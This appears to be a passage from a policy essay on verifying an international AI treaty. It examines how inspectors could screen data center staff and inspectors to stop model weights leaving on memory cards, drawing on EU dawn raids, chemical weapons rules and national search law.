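The risk of being caught in a random search depends on the number of trips through the gate, however much data goes out on each. If a host split the weights of Kimi K3 among 13 employees with small cards, guards would have a 75% chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 10% if one employee carried a single large card. Splitting the files gets around a limit on storage capacity, but it makes random searches more likely to catch someone.

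The formula also assumes that searches are independent, which makes it too optimistic if the thief keeps using the same hiding place. Suppose half of all hiding places always fool the guards and the other half never do. The average *d* is still 0.5, but the chance of catching someone who uses one hiding place ten times falls from 65% to 45%. Guards should therefore vary how they search as well as whom they search.

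#### Fifteen false alarms

Suppose 300 people leave in a day, all of them go through a machine, and it wrongly stops 5% of those who are carrying nothing:

*300 × 0.05 = 15 false alarms*

If each one leads to a five-minute hand search, a single team of guards needs 75 minutes a day for the 15 searches. The guards would do nearly 100 searches over the six and a half days that inspectors could watch the exits on the slowest chemical weapons timetable.

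Sending people through again after they empty their pockets would clear many of them, but an artificial hip sets off the machine every time. Screening only one person in five would reduce the number to three a day, but would also cut the chance of catching a courier by four-fifths.

Even when there is a courier, an alarm is weak evidence that the person stopped is carrying a card. If one of the 300 has a card and the machine has an even chance of detecting it, there will be about 15 false alarms and an average of half a true one, so roughly 3% of alarms will be the courier's. Nearly everyone stopped would be a technician with a harmless item such as a belt buckle, and guards would have to treat them accordingly.

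### Might a 10% risk be enough?

A 10% chance of detection may matter more to a state than to a thief. If the state cheats only when it can stay hidden, as Cankaya assumes, a single discovery ruins its plan, so it is much easier to defend against than an open attacker who can keep trying. The inspecting side can also add other methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk. If an exit search has a 10% chance of exposing a removal, and server logs and staff interviews each have a 20% chance, the three together have a 42% chance, provided they fail independently.

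A search with a 10% chance of detection deters the host only if the host would lose more than ten times as much by getting caught as it expects to gain. That may well be true for a host that believes the inspectors will otherwise find nothing. It has a clean verdict to lose, and if the original is well hidden, it can leave the files where they are. A modest chance of detection is least effective against a host that expects inspectors to find the original, which is the case that matters most. That host has much less to lose from getting caught with a copy, and the copy may be its only way to keep the model.

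They are also weaker because the host can blame a card on a dishonest employee, which makes getting caught less damaging, and because it can rehearse on its own equipment. A host that has sent a card through the same model of detector 200 times without an alarm will not believe that *d* is 0.5.

Random searches are still worth doing because they take few resources and the host can't predict who will be searched. But they aren't enough on their own, and the same number of searches would cover a larger share of the people leaving if fewer passed through the gate.

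### Fewer people to search

#### A minimum crew

Suppose guards can search 20 people at the end of a shift, and each search has a 50% chance of finding a card the person is carrying. If 100 people leave, the guards can search a fifth of them, so a single card has a 10% chance of discovery. If the site runs with a crew of 20, they can search everyone, and the chance rises to 50%.

A data center could probably manage this for a few days. It would still need guards and people to watch the power and cooling, but it could leave failed drives and chips in place and postpone deliveries and building work. A large training run would suffer, since hardware fails often and has to be replaced. The other drawback is that 80 people have to go home at the start to leave a small crew, and any of them could be the courier. Inspectors would want to do their most thorough search during that one departure.

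Inspectors practised with a similar freeze during a disarmament experiment at Menzingen in Switzerland, where the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested whether satellites could monitor a lockdown of the site. Its partner, Open Nuclear Network, obtained two optical and two radar images from different times of one day in March (UNIDIR, 2023). Four images a day might show that a lorry had moved, but probably not that a technician had walked to his car.

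#### Sealed halls, locked ports and counted drives

Limiting who can reach the servers would leave fewer people with data to carry out. The host could seal the data halls it doesn't currently need, with an agreed procedure for breaking a seal in a fire or leak. It would also have to cut or limit the network connections of the computers inside, which could otherwise send files to an office.

The facility could also fit physical locks to the ports on its servers, which inspectors would check. Checking a random sample works badly, because a courier needs only one open port. If exactly one of 10,000 servers has an open port, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The same check would almost certainly find an open port if 1% of the servers had one. Logs of inserted devices are a better guide, if they are genuine, because they cover every server.

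Drives should be counted against the inventory before the crew goes home, while the people who could explain a discrepancy are still there. Like the inventories at classified sites, this count covers only official drives.

Inspectors outside the perimeter have only the host's word that the halls are sealed and the ports locked, so these measures can replace searches at the gate only if inspectors get inside quickly.

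### What the MIRI design monitors all the time

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI avoids the problem of late access by assuming that monitoring never stops. It lists the following as under continuous watch:

- who enters or leaves the data center, and which devices they interact with while inside;
- the perimeter around the facility;
- the cabling of the network taps and other sensors that the inspecting side has installed;
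- suspicious radio or sound from the servers, which sensors pick up and report only as an alarm.

Other equipment gets occasional inspections at random. Cankaya expects cameras and sensors to do the watching, or even vetted guards from diverse backgrounds.

The listed measures are mainly meant to stop anyone from replacing or altering the verification equipment, and they don't include searching pockets. A technician could carry a memory card past the cameras in his sock. But inspectors could use the record of who handled which server to decide whom to screen, and that record would already exist when a suspicion arose. The cameras would also already be running on the first day after notice of an inspection. At an undeclared site, a challenge inspection would begin without any of these measures or records.

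Cankaya also considers inspectors as possible couriers. A hostile state could try to use them to steal the host's models, and Cankaya suggests that the host may insist on mixed teams whose members watch each other. It would be reasonable for inspectors and technicians to go through the same checkpoint, each watched by the other side.

### How competition raids do it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already inspects companies that have every reason to hide files. When it suspects a cartel, its inspectors arrive unannounced at the company's offices, in what lawyers call a dawn raid. The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024):

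- Inspectors may search all of the company's storage media, down to USB sticks. They may also search phones and other devices that staff own but use for work, if they find them on the premises.
- They may keep selected media under their control until the on-site inspection ends, or until they have made an exact copy.
- They may seal rooms and records.
- The company must carry out technical tasks on request, such as blocking user accounts, disconnecting computers from the network or removing drives. Inspectors can ask for log files to see how it did so.
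- From the moment it learns of the inspection, the company must preserve evidence and tell its staff to do the same.

Inspectors will wait only briefly for the company's lawyers before they start. A chemical weapons inspector may have to wait outside for days.

None of these powers allows inspectors to search a person, so a manager could keep a memory card hidden in his sock throughout an inspection. The Commission relies instead on the company's duty to produce its records in full, and on fines when it doesn't. Under Regulation 1/2003, as published on EUR-Lex (2009), a company can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstruction, even if the obstruction was only negligent. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection can also face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

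Actual fines have stayed well below the limit. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024).

| Company | Obstruction | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | Broken seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | Broken seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Two Czech energy companies | Use of a blocked email account, diverted emails | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
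| IFF | Deleted WhatsApp messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

National authorities fine companies for deleted messages too. Clifford Chance's *Deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024) mentions fines of €1.89 million in the Netherlands and €2.4 million in Poland.

#### The phone and the seal

In 2023, inspectors raided IFF, an American maker of flavours and fragrances, and asked to see some employees' phones. On one phone, forensic specialists noticed that a senior employee had deleted messages to a competitor after he learned of the inspection. They recovered the messages, and the company immediately admitted the deletion, which halved its fine. Inspectors at an AI site could also ask for phones, but they could not count on recovering anything from a memory card that had been encrypted and then wiped.

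In the E.ON case, which began in Munich in May 2006, the inspectors couldn't finish in one day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. According to the Commission's account, reproduced in EUbusiness' *Commission fine on E.ON for breach of seal during inspection* (2008), E.ON first suggested that a cleaner had moved the seal while wiping the door, and later blamed vibrations, humidity and the seal's age. E.ON had also said that the Commission held the only key to the room, but 20 keys turned out to be in circulation.

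In *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld E.ON's fine over a broken seal on a room of documents. Nobody established whether anything had left the room, because the inspectors had not yet listed all the documents, but the Commission didn't have to prove that anything had. The Court said that a company can't escape a fine by merely suggesting that a seal might have been defective.

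AI inspectors could copy this directly. They should fit their own lock, and photograph and count what is in the room before they seal it. The treaty should make a broken seal a violation in itself. This last rule matters most for data, because someone can copy a file without anything going missing.

#### Where the model falls short

The penalties are too low to reliably deter obstruction. The fine for a cartel can reach 10% of a company's turnover, ten times the maximum for obstruction. A company facing the full 10% comes out ahead if destroying the evidence gives it more than a one-in-ten chance of escaping that fine, even if it is certain to pay the 1%. The Commission says fines for tampering should be high enough to make the risk not worth taking, but it can't exceed the legal limit. A treaty would need to close this gap, because the violation inspectors were trying to prove could be worth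 far more to a state than a cartel is to a company.

The process is also slow. The E.ON judgment came six and a half years after the raid. In December 2025, the Commission raided the online retailer Temu in Dublin under separate rules on foreign subsidies, and in July 2026 it charged Temu with failing to provide information and records during the raid. Temu says it complied with every request, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026).

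The Commission can also call on courts and national authorities for support. With a judge's approval, it can search employees' homes for business records, which would be one way to trace a memory card that someone took out before the inspectors arrived. An AI inspectorate would have to ask the inspected state to search homes on its behalf.

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003 and expects to have a draft in the first half of 2027, according to *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown of a conference on the subject. Speakers there discussed orders to preserve data, which newer EU laws on digital companies already include, and pointed out that a company can't easily preserve all its data. A data center that overwrites thousands of terabytes of checkpoints a day certainly couldn't. An order to a data center should therefore cover a few important records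 that take up little space, such as door records, server logs and the latest checkpoint, as well as the video from the exits.

### When a search turns up a card

Most of the cards that guards found would contain holiday photos. Some might contain trade secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty, and inspectors would have no right to read those. The two sides need a procedure that preserves the card without settling who may look at it:

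1. The guard puts the card into a numbered tamper-evident bag without plugging it into anything. Both sides sign the bag, and the owner gets a receipt.
2. A reader that both sides have inspected, with no network connection, calculates a fingerprint of everything on the card and displays nothing else. Both sides write the fingerprint down and seal the card again.
3. The card goes into a safe with two locks. Each side holds one key.
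4. The two sides agree later on who may examine the contents, and how.

Hashing a full 2 TB card takes about five and a half hours at 100 MB/s, so sealing comes first. Once the hash is recorded, the host can't swap the files for harmless ones, and the inspectors can't add any, without changing it. The European Commission does something similar for companies by providing a hash value with the sample data set on its *Inspections* page.

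A treaty register would contain fingerprints of individual files, not of whole cards. To check a card against the register, someone would have to hash each file on it, which only works if the files aren't encrypted.

The safe would probably have to stay on the site. When the Commission runs out of time, it can take a copy of the data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and open it with the company present, or leave the envelope with the company for a later visit. A host would be unlikely to let model weights go abroad in an envelope, and Cankaya's design rules out removing confidential data even in encrypted form. The host could break open the safe after the inspectors left, but the inspectors would see the damage when they returned. The treaty should treat a missing card like a broken seal.

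In many cases, the owner could settle the matter quickly by entering a password and showing that the card is full of photos. Otherwise, the card could go into an isolated system on the site that answers only an agreed question, such as whether the card contains a file of model weights above a certain size. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that could run such confidential tests. They think this kind of verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, so an early treaty might have to leave some cards in the safe until it exists.

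The remaining case is an encrypted card for which nobody provides the key. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, or presume that it indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be unfair to a host whose employee was stealing from it, since the employee would have his own reasons to withhold the password. The host could still hand over the server logs for the hours before the search and let inspectors interview the employee, and the presumption is much easier to justify if it refuses to do that as well.

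## Would a host accept the screening of its staff?

Most of these requests need the host's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats verification as a technical problem but warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical limits do. With staff screening, the host's lawyers would probably object before its guards did. A government may need to pass a new law before anyone can order a technician to walk through a metal detector, even though guards can set one up in an hour.

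### American law: consent or a warrant

Paragraph 41 in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it take account of its constitutional rules on property and on searches and seizures. The host may not use those rules to conceal a violation. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the United States would still be complying with the convention if the Fourth Amendment forced it to limit an inspection. The analysis adds that a state needs a legitimate reason to invoke these protections but doesn't have to state it. Inspectors would find it hard to tell a real constitutional obstacle from an excuse.

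The domestic rules come from the US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), which is now part of the US Code's *Title 22*. For a challenge inspection of a private site, they work as follows:

1. The government asks the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent. That person may refuse "for any reason or no reason".
2. After a refusal, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and pass on the evidence that the accusing state provided.
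3. The warrant names the inspectors and lists the areas, documents, data and computers they may inspect.

A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, for which the government mainly has to show that the treaty body selected the site by the agreed procedure. Under an AI treaty, a state could declare its large data centers and accept routine visits, which would let inspectors in without anyone having to show probable cause. The president can deny any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, though the convention doesn't provide for such a veto.

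Unless the convention requires it, an inspection under the act may not extend to research data, personnel data or people leaving the facility. Research data is a minor concern at most chemical plants. At an AI site, training logs and evaluation results are arguably research data, so an AI law that copied this list could exclude much of what inspectors came to see. Excluding people leaving the facility also makes it harder for an American site to volunteer for a bag check. The convention permits extra exit procedures by agreement but doesn't require them, so the company would probably have to run the check outside the inspection, as its own security measure.

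A warrant for the site wouldn't be enough to search its staff. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a bar and its bartender, and the Supreme Court held that this didn't entitle them to search the customers. A judge would want grounds for suspecting each technician individually. If 100 people leave and inspectors believe one of them has a memory card, there is a 1% chance that any given person has it.

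### Could staff agree in advance?

An employer could make exit searches a condition of the job. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private companies, and American warehouses and shops routinely search staff as they leave. But the employees' agreement might not cover a search on behalf of a treaty body.

A private company's search may count as a government search if the government asks for it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had encouraged them. It then upheld the tests without requiring a warrant or any suspicion of the individual worker, since a train crew's mistakes can kill people. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a law requiring exit searches at large AI data centers, and could cite the searches that American nuclear plants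 already carry out. It is uncertain whether a court would consider a smuggled memory card as dangerous as smuggled plutonium.

The wording of the agreement also matters, because American courts judge consent by what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover. An employee who signed a form about the theft of company property is unlikely to have agreed to a search for evidence against the company, especially with foreign officials watching. The form would have to name the treaty body, describe what the guards are looking for and explain what happens to anything they find.

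The US Code also bars the government from requiring people to waive a constitutional right for the purposes of the Chemical Weapons Convention in return for a federal contract or benefit. If an AI law contained the same clause, an AI company could presumably still ask its staff for a waiver, but the government couldn't make the company's contracts depend on it. An employee who has signed a waiver may also change her mind at the gate. Her employer could dismiss her for refusing to be screened, but detaining her would be legally much riskier, so she might leave with a memory card.

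The two best-known American cases on exit searches at work are about pay, so they don't settle any of this. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), workers who packed Amazon orders in Nevada said they spent about 25 minutes a day on theft screening. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law didn't entitle them to pay for that time, because the screening wasn't an integral and indispensable part of the work they were hired to do. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), California's highest court reached the opposite result under state law. Apple's shop staff had to let managers check their bags and personal Apple devices when they left, and the staff said this usually took 5 to 20 minutes. Apple later settled for about $30 million.

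Neither court decided whether the searches were lawful, but the cases help to estimate the cost of screening. If 200 people a day each lost 25 minutes, the site would owe them about 83 hours of pay a day, or 540 hours over the six and a half days that inspectors could spend at the exits. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is roughly $32,500, which a treaty body could easily reimburse.

### European and Chinese law

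Under the European Convention on Human Rights, searching someone's clothes or bag interferes with their right to private life, so the search needs a clear legal basis and proper limits. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British power to stop and search people without suspicion, because the law put too few limits on the police. The court distinguished these searches from airport searches, since travellers choose to fly and can leave things at home. Data center staff fall between the two cases, because they can know about the searches before they take the job, but giving up a job is harder than giving up a flight.

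The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would cover exit logs, video of staff and the contents of a seized phone. European data protection authorities think employees can rarely give valid consent, because they depend on the employer who asks for it. The host would therefore need another legal basis, most plausibly a national law that requires the screening. Governments might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply, because it leaves national security to member states. If it does apply, the host would also have to follow the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad to give the logs to an international organisation. A simple precaution would be to give each employee a number and keep the list of names at the site until inspectors have a reason to ask about someone.

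Many European employers would also have to negotiate with a works council, a body that the staff elect. German law gives the council a say over rules of conduct at work and over equipment that can monitor employees, so a new exit search with cameras would need its agreement or a decision by a conciliation board. Neither is likely within the 48 hours that inspectors may need to reach the perimeter. But works councils do agree to searches. In 2013 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld an agreement that let a perfume distribution centre check the bags of randomly selected workers as they left. The council also has no say over matters that a statute already regulates, so a law implementing an AI treaty could avoid a last-minute negotiation by setting out the search in detail.

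In China, the constitution forbids unlawful searches of citizens, and labour law penalises employers who carry them out. The law is stricter about what can be done with anything the guards find. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, restricts taking secrets out of the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and companies need a security review before they export data that the government considers important. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement body, and a Chinese operator would be unlikely to hand over a card before finding out.

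These laws leave the decision to the government, which can give approvals that a company is not allowed to give. In the United States, by contrast, the government may want an inspection that a company or judge can block. China already admits inspectors under other treaties. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* points out that the IAEA carries out inspections there alongside two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. An AI treaty could similarly put a Chinese authority in charge of the search while inspectors watch.

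### Meeting the host's objections

Even where the law allows a search, the host may not want one. Its most emotional objection would probably be to foreign officials touching its citizens, and the best answer is to let only the host's own guards touch them. Arms control rules have let the host do other tasks itself. When chemical inspectors need a sample at an American site, the US Code lets the owner or operator decide whether its own people or the inspectors take it. Under the INF Treaty on missiles, only the host could operate the measuring devices, at the inspectors' request, according to Greco (1991), *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

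At the gate, an inspector could stand two metres away and ask the guard to check a pocket again. But a guard who is in on the plan can feel the card and say nothing, so inspectors should at least choose who gets searched and watch the guard's hands.

A more serious objection is that seized phones and cards may hold trade secrets. Sealing the device at the site and recording only its fingerprint, as described earlier, would deal with most of this. Paragraph 44 of Part X of the rules for chemical inspectors also bars them from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant. A 1991 draft that Greco describes had a category for information that inspectors may not take off the premises, which would suit seized cards well.

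The host would still want compensation if something leaked. Section 103 of the American act lets companies sue the US government over harm caused by the international inspectors, who themselves have immunity. But a frontier model's weights could be worth billions, and a government might hesitate to accept that liability.

Some staff may quit rather than accept searches. They are less likely to quit if they knew about the searches when they took the job, and if the site pays them for the wait. A bag check would be one of the milder intrusions at sites that follow the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which provides for interviews with the most trusted employees and their references, intensive monitoring of how they use sensitive systems, and restrictions after they leave. Cleaners and contractors at ordinary data centers haven't agreed to anything like this. Random selection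 would help with them, because colleagues would have no reason to think that the guards suspect the person picked.

The operator will also worry about disruption. An agreed limit on the wait is better than a promise to be quick. Suppose the two sides agree that nobody may wait more than 15 minutes, and three guards each need two minutes per person. The guards can search 21 people in that time, or about a fifth of a shift of 100. The operator can shorten the queue by providing more guards, so it has some control over the trade-off between short waits and thorough screening.

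### What a refusal tells the inspectors

A host that refuses a search may be hiding something, but it may also have a works council, a strict constitution or a very valuable model. How much inspectors can infer depends on how often an innocent host would refuse the same request:

*odds of a violation after refusal = odds before × (chance that a guilty host refuses ÷ chance that an innocent host refuses)*

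Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20% chance that the host has broken the treaty. If they ask to search staff by hand themselves, a guilty host might refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 60%. A refusal would then raise their estimate only to 27%. If they ask instead to watch the host's guards check bags, a guilty host might refuse 50% of the time and an innocent one 10%. A refusal would then raise their estimate to 56%.

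These percentages are invented, but the ratio matters more than the exact values. Refusing a modest request is more suspicious than refusing an intrusive one, so inspectors have a good reason to start with modest requests. Chemical inspectors are already instructed to do this under paragraph 45 of Part X.

Treaties also require a host that refuses access to offer something else instead. Under paragraph 42 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe went further and, as Greco explains, let a state refuse a challenge inspection altogether if it gave all reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The host's escorts could also refuse to open a container with any dimension under two metres, but they had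 to declare whether it held such weapons.

An AI treaty could adopt that last rule for bags. If a host refused to let anyone open a technician's rucksack, an official would have to sign a statement that it contained no storage media from the site. The statement wouldn't prove anything, but if files from the site turned up elsewhere, the host couldn't blame a misunderstanding.

Signed statements are still self-reporting, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that self-reporting doesn't replace external verification. The host would have to add evidence that inspectors can test:

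- It could produce records that match fingerprints lodged before the inspection.
- It could let inspectors interview the staff whom it won't search. Under Part II of the chemical rules, the host's representatives may sit in and object to questions, so employees might not speak freely.
- It could run an agreed test on its files in a way that shows inspectors only the result.

The third option works like the confidential tests proposed for seized cards. According to Lawfare, the other side can verify that the host used the right code and data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says such verification already works on a limited scale for less sensitive computing, using security features in recent Nvidia chips. Extremely sensitive computing would first need serious investment in data center security. A host could therefore offer such a test for an ordinary model sooner than for a secret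 one.

None of these alternatives shows that no copy has left the site. They can still satisfy paragraph 42, because it concerns the suspected violation rather than the card. If the records and tests show that the site never trained a prohibited model, what the technician was carrying matters much less. The treaty should set a deadline for this evidence so that the inspectors receive it before they have to leave.

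### Who searches the inspectors?

A host that lets foreign specialists into its data halls also has to worry about what they carry out. An inspector who has been shown where the servers are could leave with the weights of the host's best model on a memory card and give them to a rival.

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex gives inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats, so the host can't arrest or detain them. Their papers and records are also inviolable, and they may send coded messages to their headquarters. If an inspector kept her notes on a memory card, the card would presumably count as a record, and the host couldn't read it.

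The host does get some protection:

- It can reject an inspector when the organisation proposes her or at any time later. A later objection takes 30 days to come into effect, and the host can't remove anyone from a team that the organisation has already announced.
- It can check the team's equipment at the point of entry, both on the way in and on the way out, and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description.
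- It can have its own people accompany the inspectors.
- If it suspects an abuse, it can take the matter up with the Director-General, who may waive an inspector's immunity from the courts.

None of this allows a guard to look in an inspector's pocket. The equipment check comes closest to what an AI site would need. Inspectors could agree to bring only devices without storage, or to leave the storage behind. To make a hidden chip harder to bring in, they could arrive with two identical devices and let the host choose one to take apart. The host would find a chip if both devices had one, and would have an even chance if only one did.

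Searching the inspectors would probably require an explicit rule. Under the annex, inspectors hold their privileges for the sake of the convention and not for their personal benefit, so a treaty body could reasonably order its staff to accept a pocket check. The host would find it easier to ask its technicians to go through a checkpoint if the inspectors had to go through it too.

#### An alarm at Natanz

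In late October 2019, an explosives detector sounded when an IAEA inspector arrived at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the detector had picked up traces of nitrates, that the inspector had slipped away to a lavatory before guards could search her more thoroughly, and that the detector didn't sound again afterwards. Iran withdrew her accreditation and briefly prevented her from leaving the country. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and called it unacceptable to keep an inspector from leaving.

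Nobody has published conclusive evidence of what the detector found. An agreed procedure would have helped both sides, such as an immediate second test in front of a colleague, with a sealed sample for each side. Without such a procedure, Iran could present the alarm as evidence of sabotage, and the IAEA could present the response as intimidation. A false alarm over a memory card could lead to a similar dispute.

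The later disputes with Iran have mostly been about whether inspectors get in at all. One accusation resembles the memory card problem. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, an Iranian member of parliament claimed that guards had found spy chips in IAEA inspectors' shoes, but he produced no public evidence. Iran and the IAEA signed an inspection protocol in Cairo that September, but it didn't end the dispute.

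In August 2026, Iran's atomic chief said the IAEA couldn't inspect the bombed sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported in September that the agency had then asked for Iran to be held accountable. At the end of November, Iran was still rejecting the agency's demands, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). A host that wants to keep inspectors out can object that there is no agreed procedure. Negotiators of an AI agreement could remove that excuse by writing the rules for the gate, including those for inspectors, in advance.

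#### Changing clothes for a mock warhead

Britain and Norway showed that inspectors will accept a lot of screening if both sides plan it together. They held exercises in Norway in 2009 and in Britain in 2010 to practise verifying the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host in the first exercise, and British officials played the inspectors. They swapped roles in the second.

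The hosts had to assume that an inspector might try to take out weapon secrets. They escorted the inspectors, restricted what they could carry, had them change into clothes the host supplied, and checked them with metal detectors. For the radiation measurements, the two countries jointly developed a device that shows only a red or green light, so the inspectors never see the secret measurement data.

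At an AI site, a change of clothes might work better than a metal detector. An inspector who leaves her own clothes in a locker and wears overalls without pockets has far fewer places to hide a memory card. The host could ask the same of technicians in the data halls. The host would still have to trust people not to hide a card in their cheek, as Edward Snowden says he did.

### The state, the operator and the tenant

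The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, would come to such talks with little trust. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft. Those accusations would make it harder to agree on a treaty that sends each side's specialists into the other's data centers.

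Researchers from China and the United States have at least begun to look for common ground. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 authors from the two countries and elsewhere. The paper starts from the idea that governments should turn their aims into concrete claims that others can check. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

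Exit searches would presumably belong to oversight, and tests that reveal only a result to proof. According to the joint work, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry. For now, the work offers a way to organise the negotiation, but no agreed answer on searching staff.

A government also has to consider who would be searched. Greco recounts that during the talks on conventional forces in Europe, France and Britain opposed inspections of weapons factories, partly because their own factories would have been open to inspectors while those in the United States and the eastern Soviet Union would not. AI has a similar imbalance because the United States has the largest share of the world's AI computing. If inspections were allocated by number of chips, American technicians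 would be searched most often. An equal annual quota of inspections for each side would be easier for Washington to accept, but it would leave more American sites unchecked.

Within a country, the company that runs the building and the company that rents it may want different things.

| | Main worry | Reason to agree | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | Espionage, and a precedent for searches at military sites | Its own inspectors get the same rights abroad | Entry to the country, and the law on searches |
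| Operator of the building | Outages, angry staff and broken contracts | It needs the government's goodwill and wants to clear its name | Guards, doors, cameras and most of the staff |
| Tenant that owns the model | Loss of its weights and its customers' data | The same search may catch a thief | Passwords, encryption keys and server logs |

AI companies aren't opposed to verification in principle. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. But it is easier to support such tools in general than to let guards search engineers' bags.

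A landlord might quickly agree to searches, since the secrets at risk belong to someone else. The tenant might object, even though it employs few of the people who would be searched. American law doesn't clearly settle whose consent counts, because under the US Code the government must ask "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge". Inspectors also need both companies to cooperate, because the landlord can hand over a card that its guards have found, but only the tenant may have the key if the files on it are encrypted.

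The chemical industry dealt with a similar problem through facility agreements, which set out in advance how inspectors may work at a particular declared site. Greco notes that chemical companies strongly supported the idea because it let them protect secrets specific to each plant, though critics thought it too expensive. There are far fewer large AI data centers than chemical plants, so the cost should be bearable. The state, the landlord and the tenant could sign an agreement on who searches, who watches, how long people may have to wait and who holds the keys to the safe. At an undeclared site, they would have to settle these details after the inspectors arrived.
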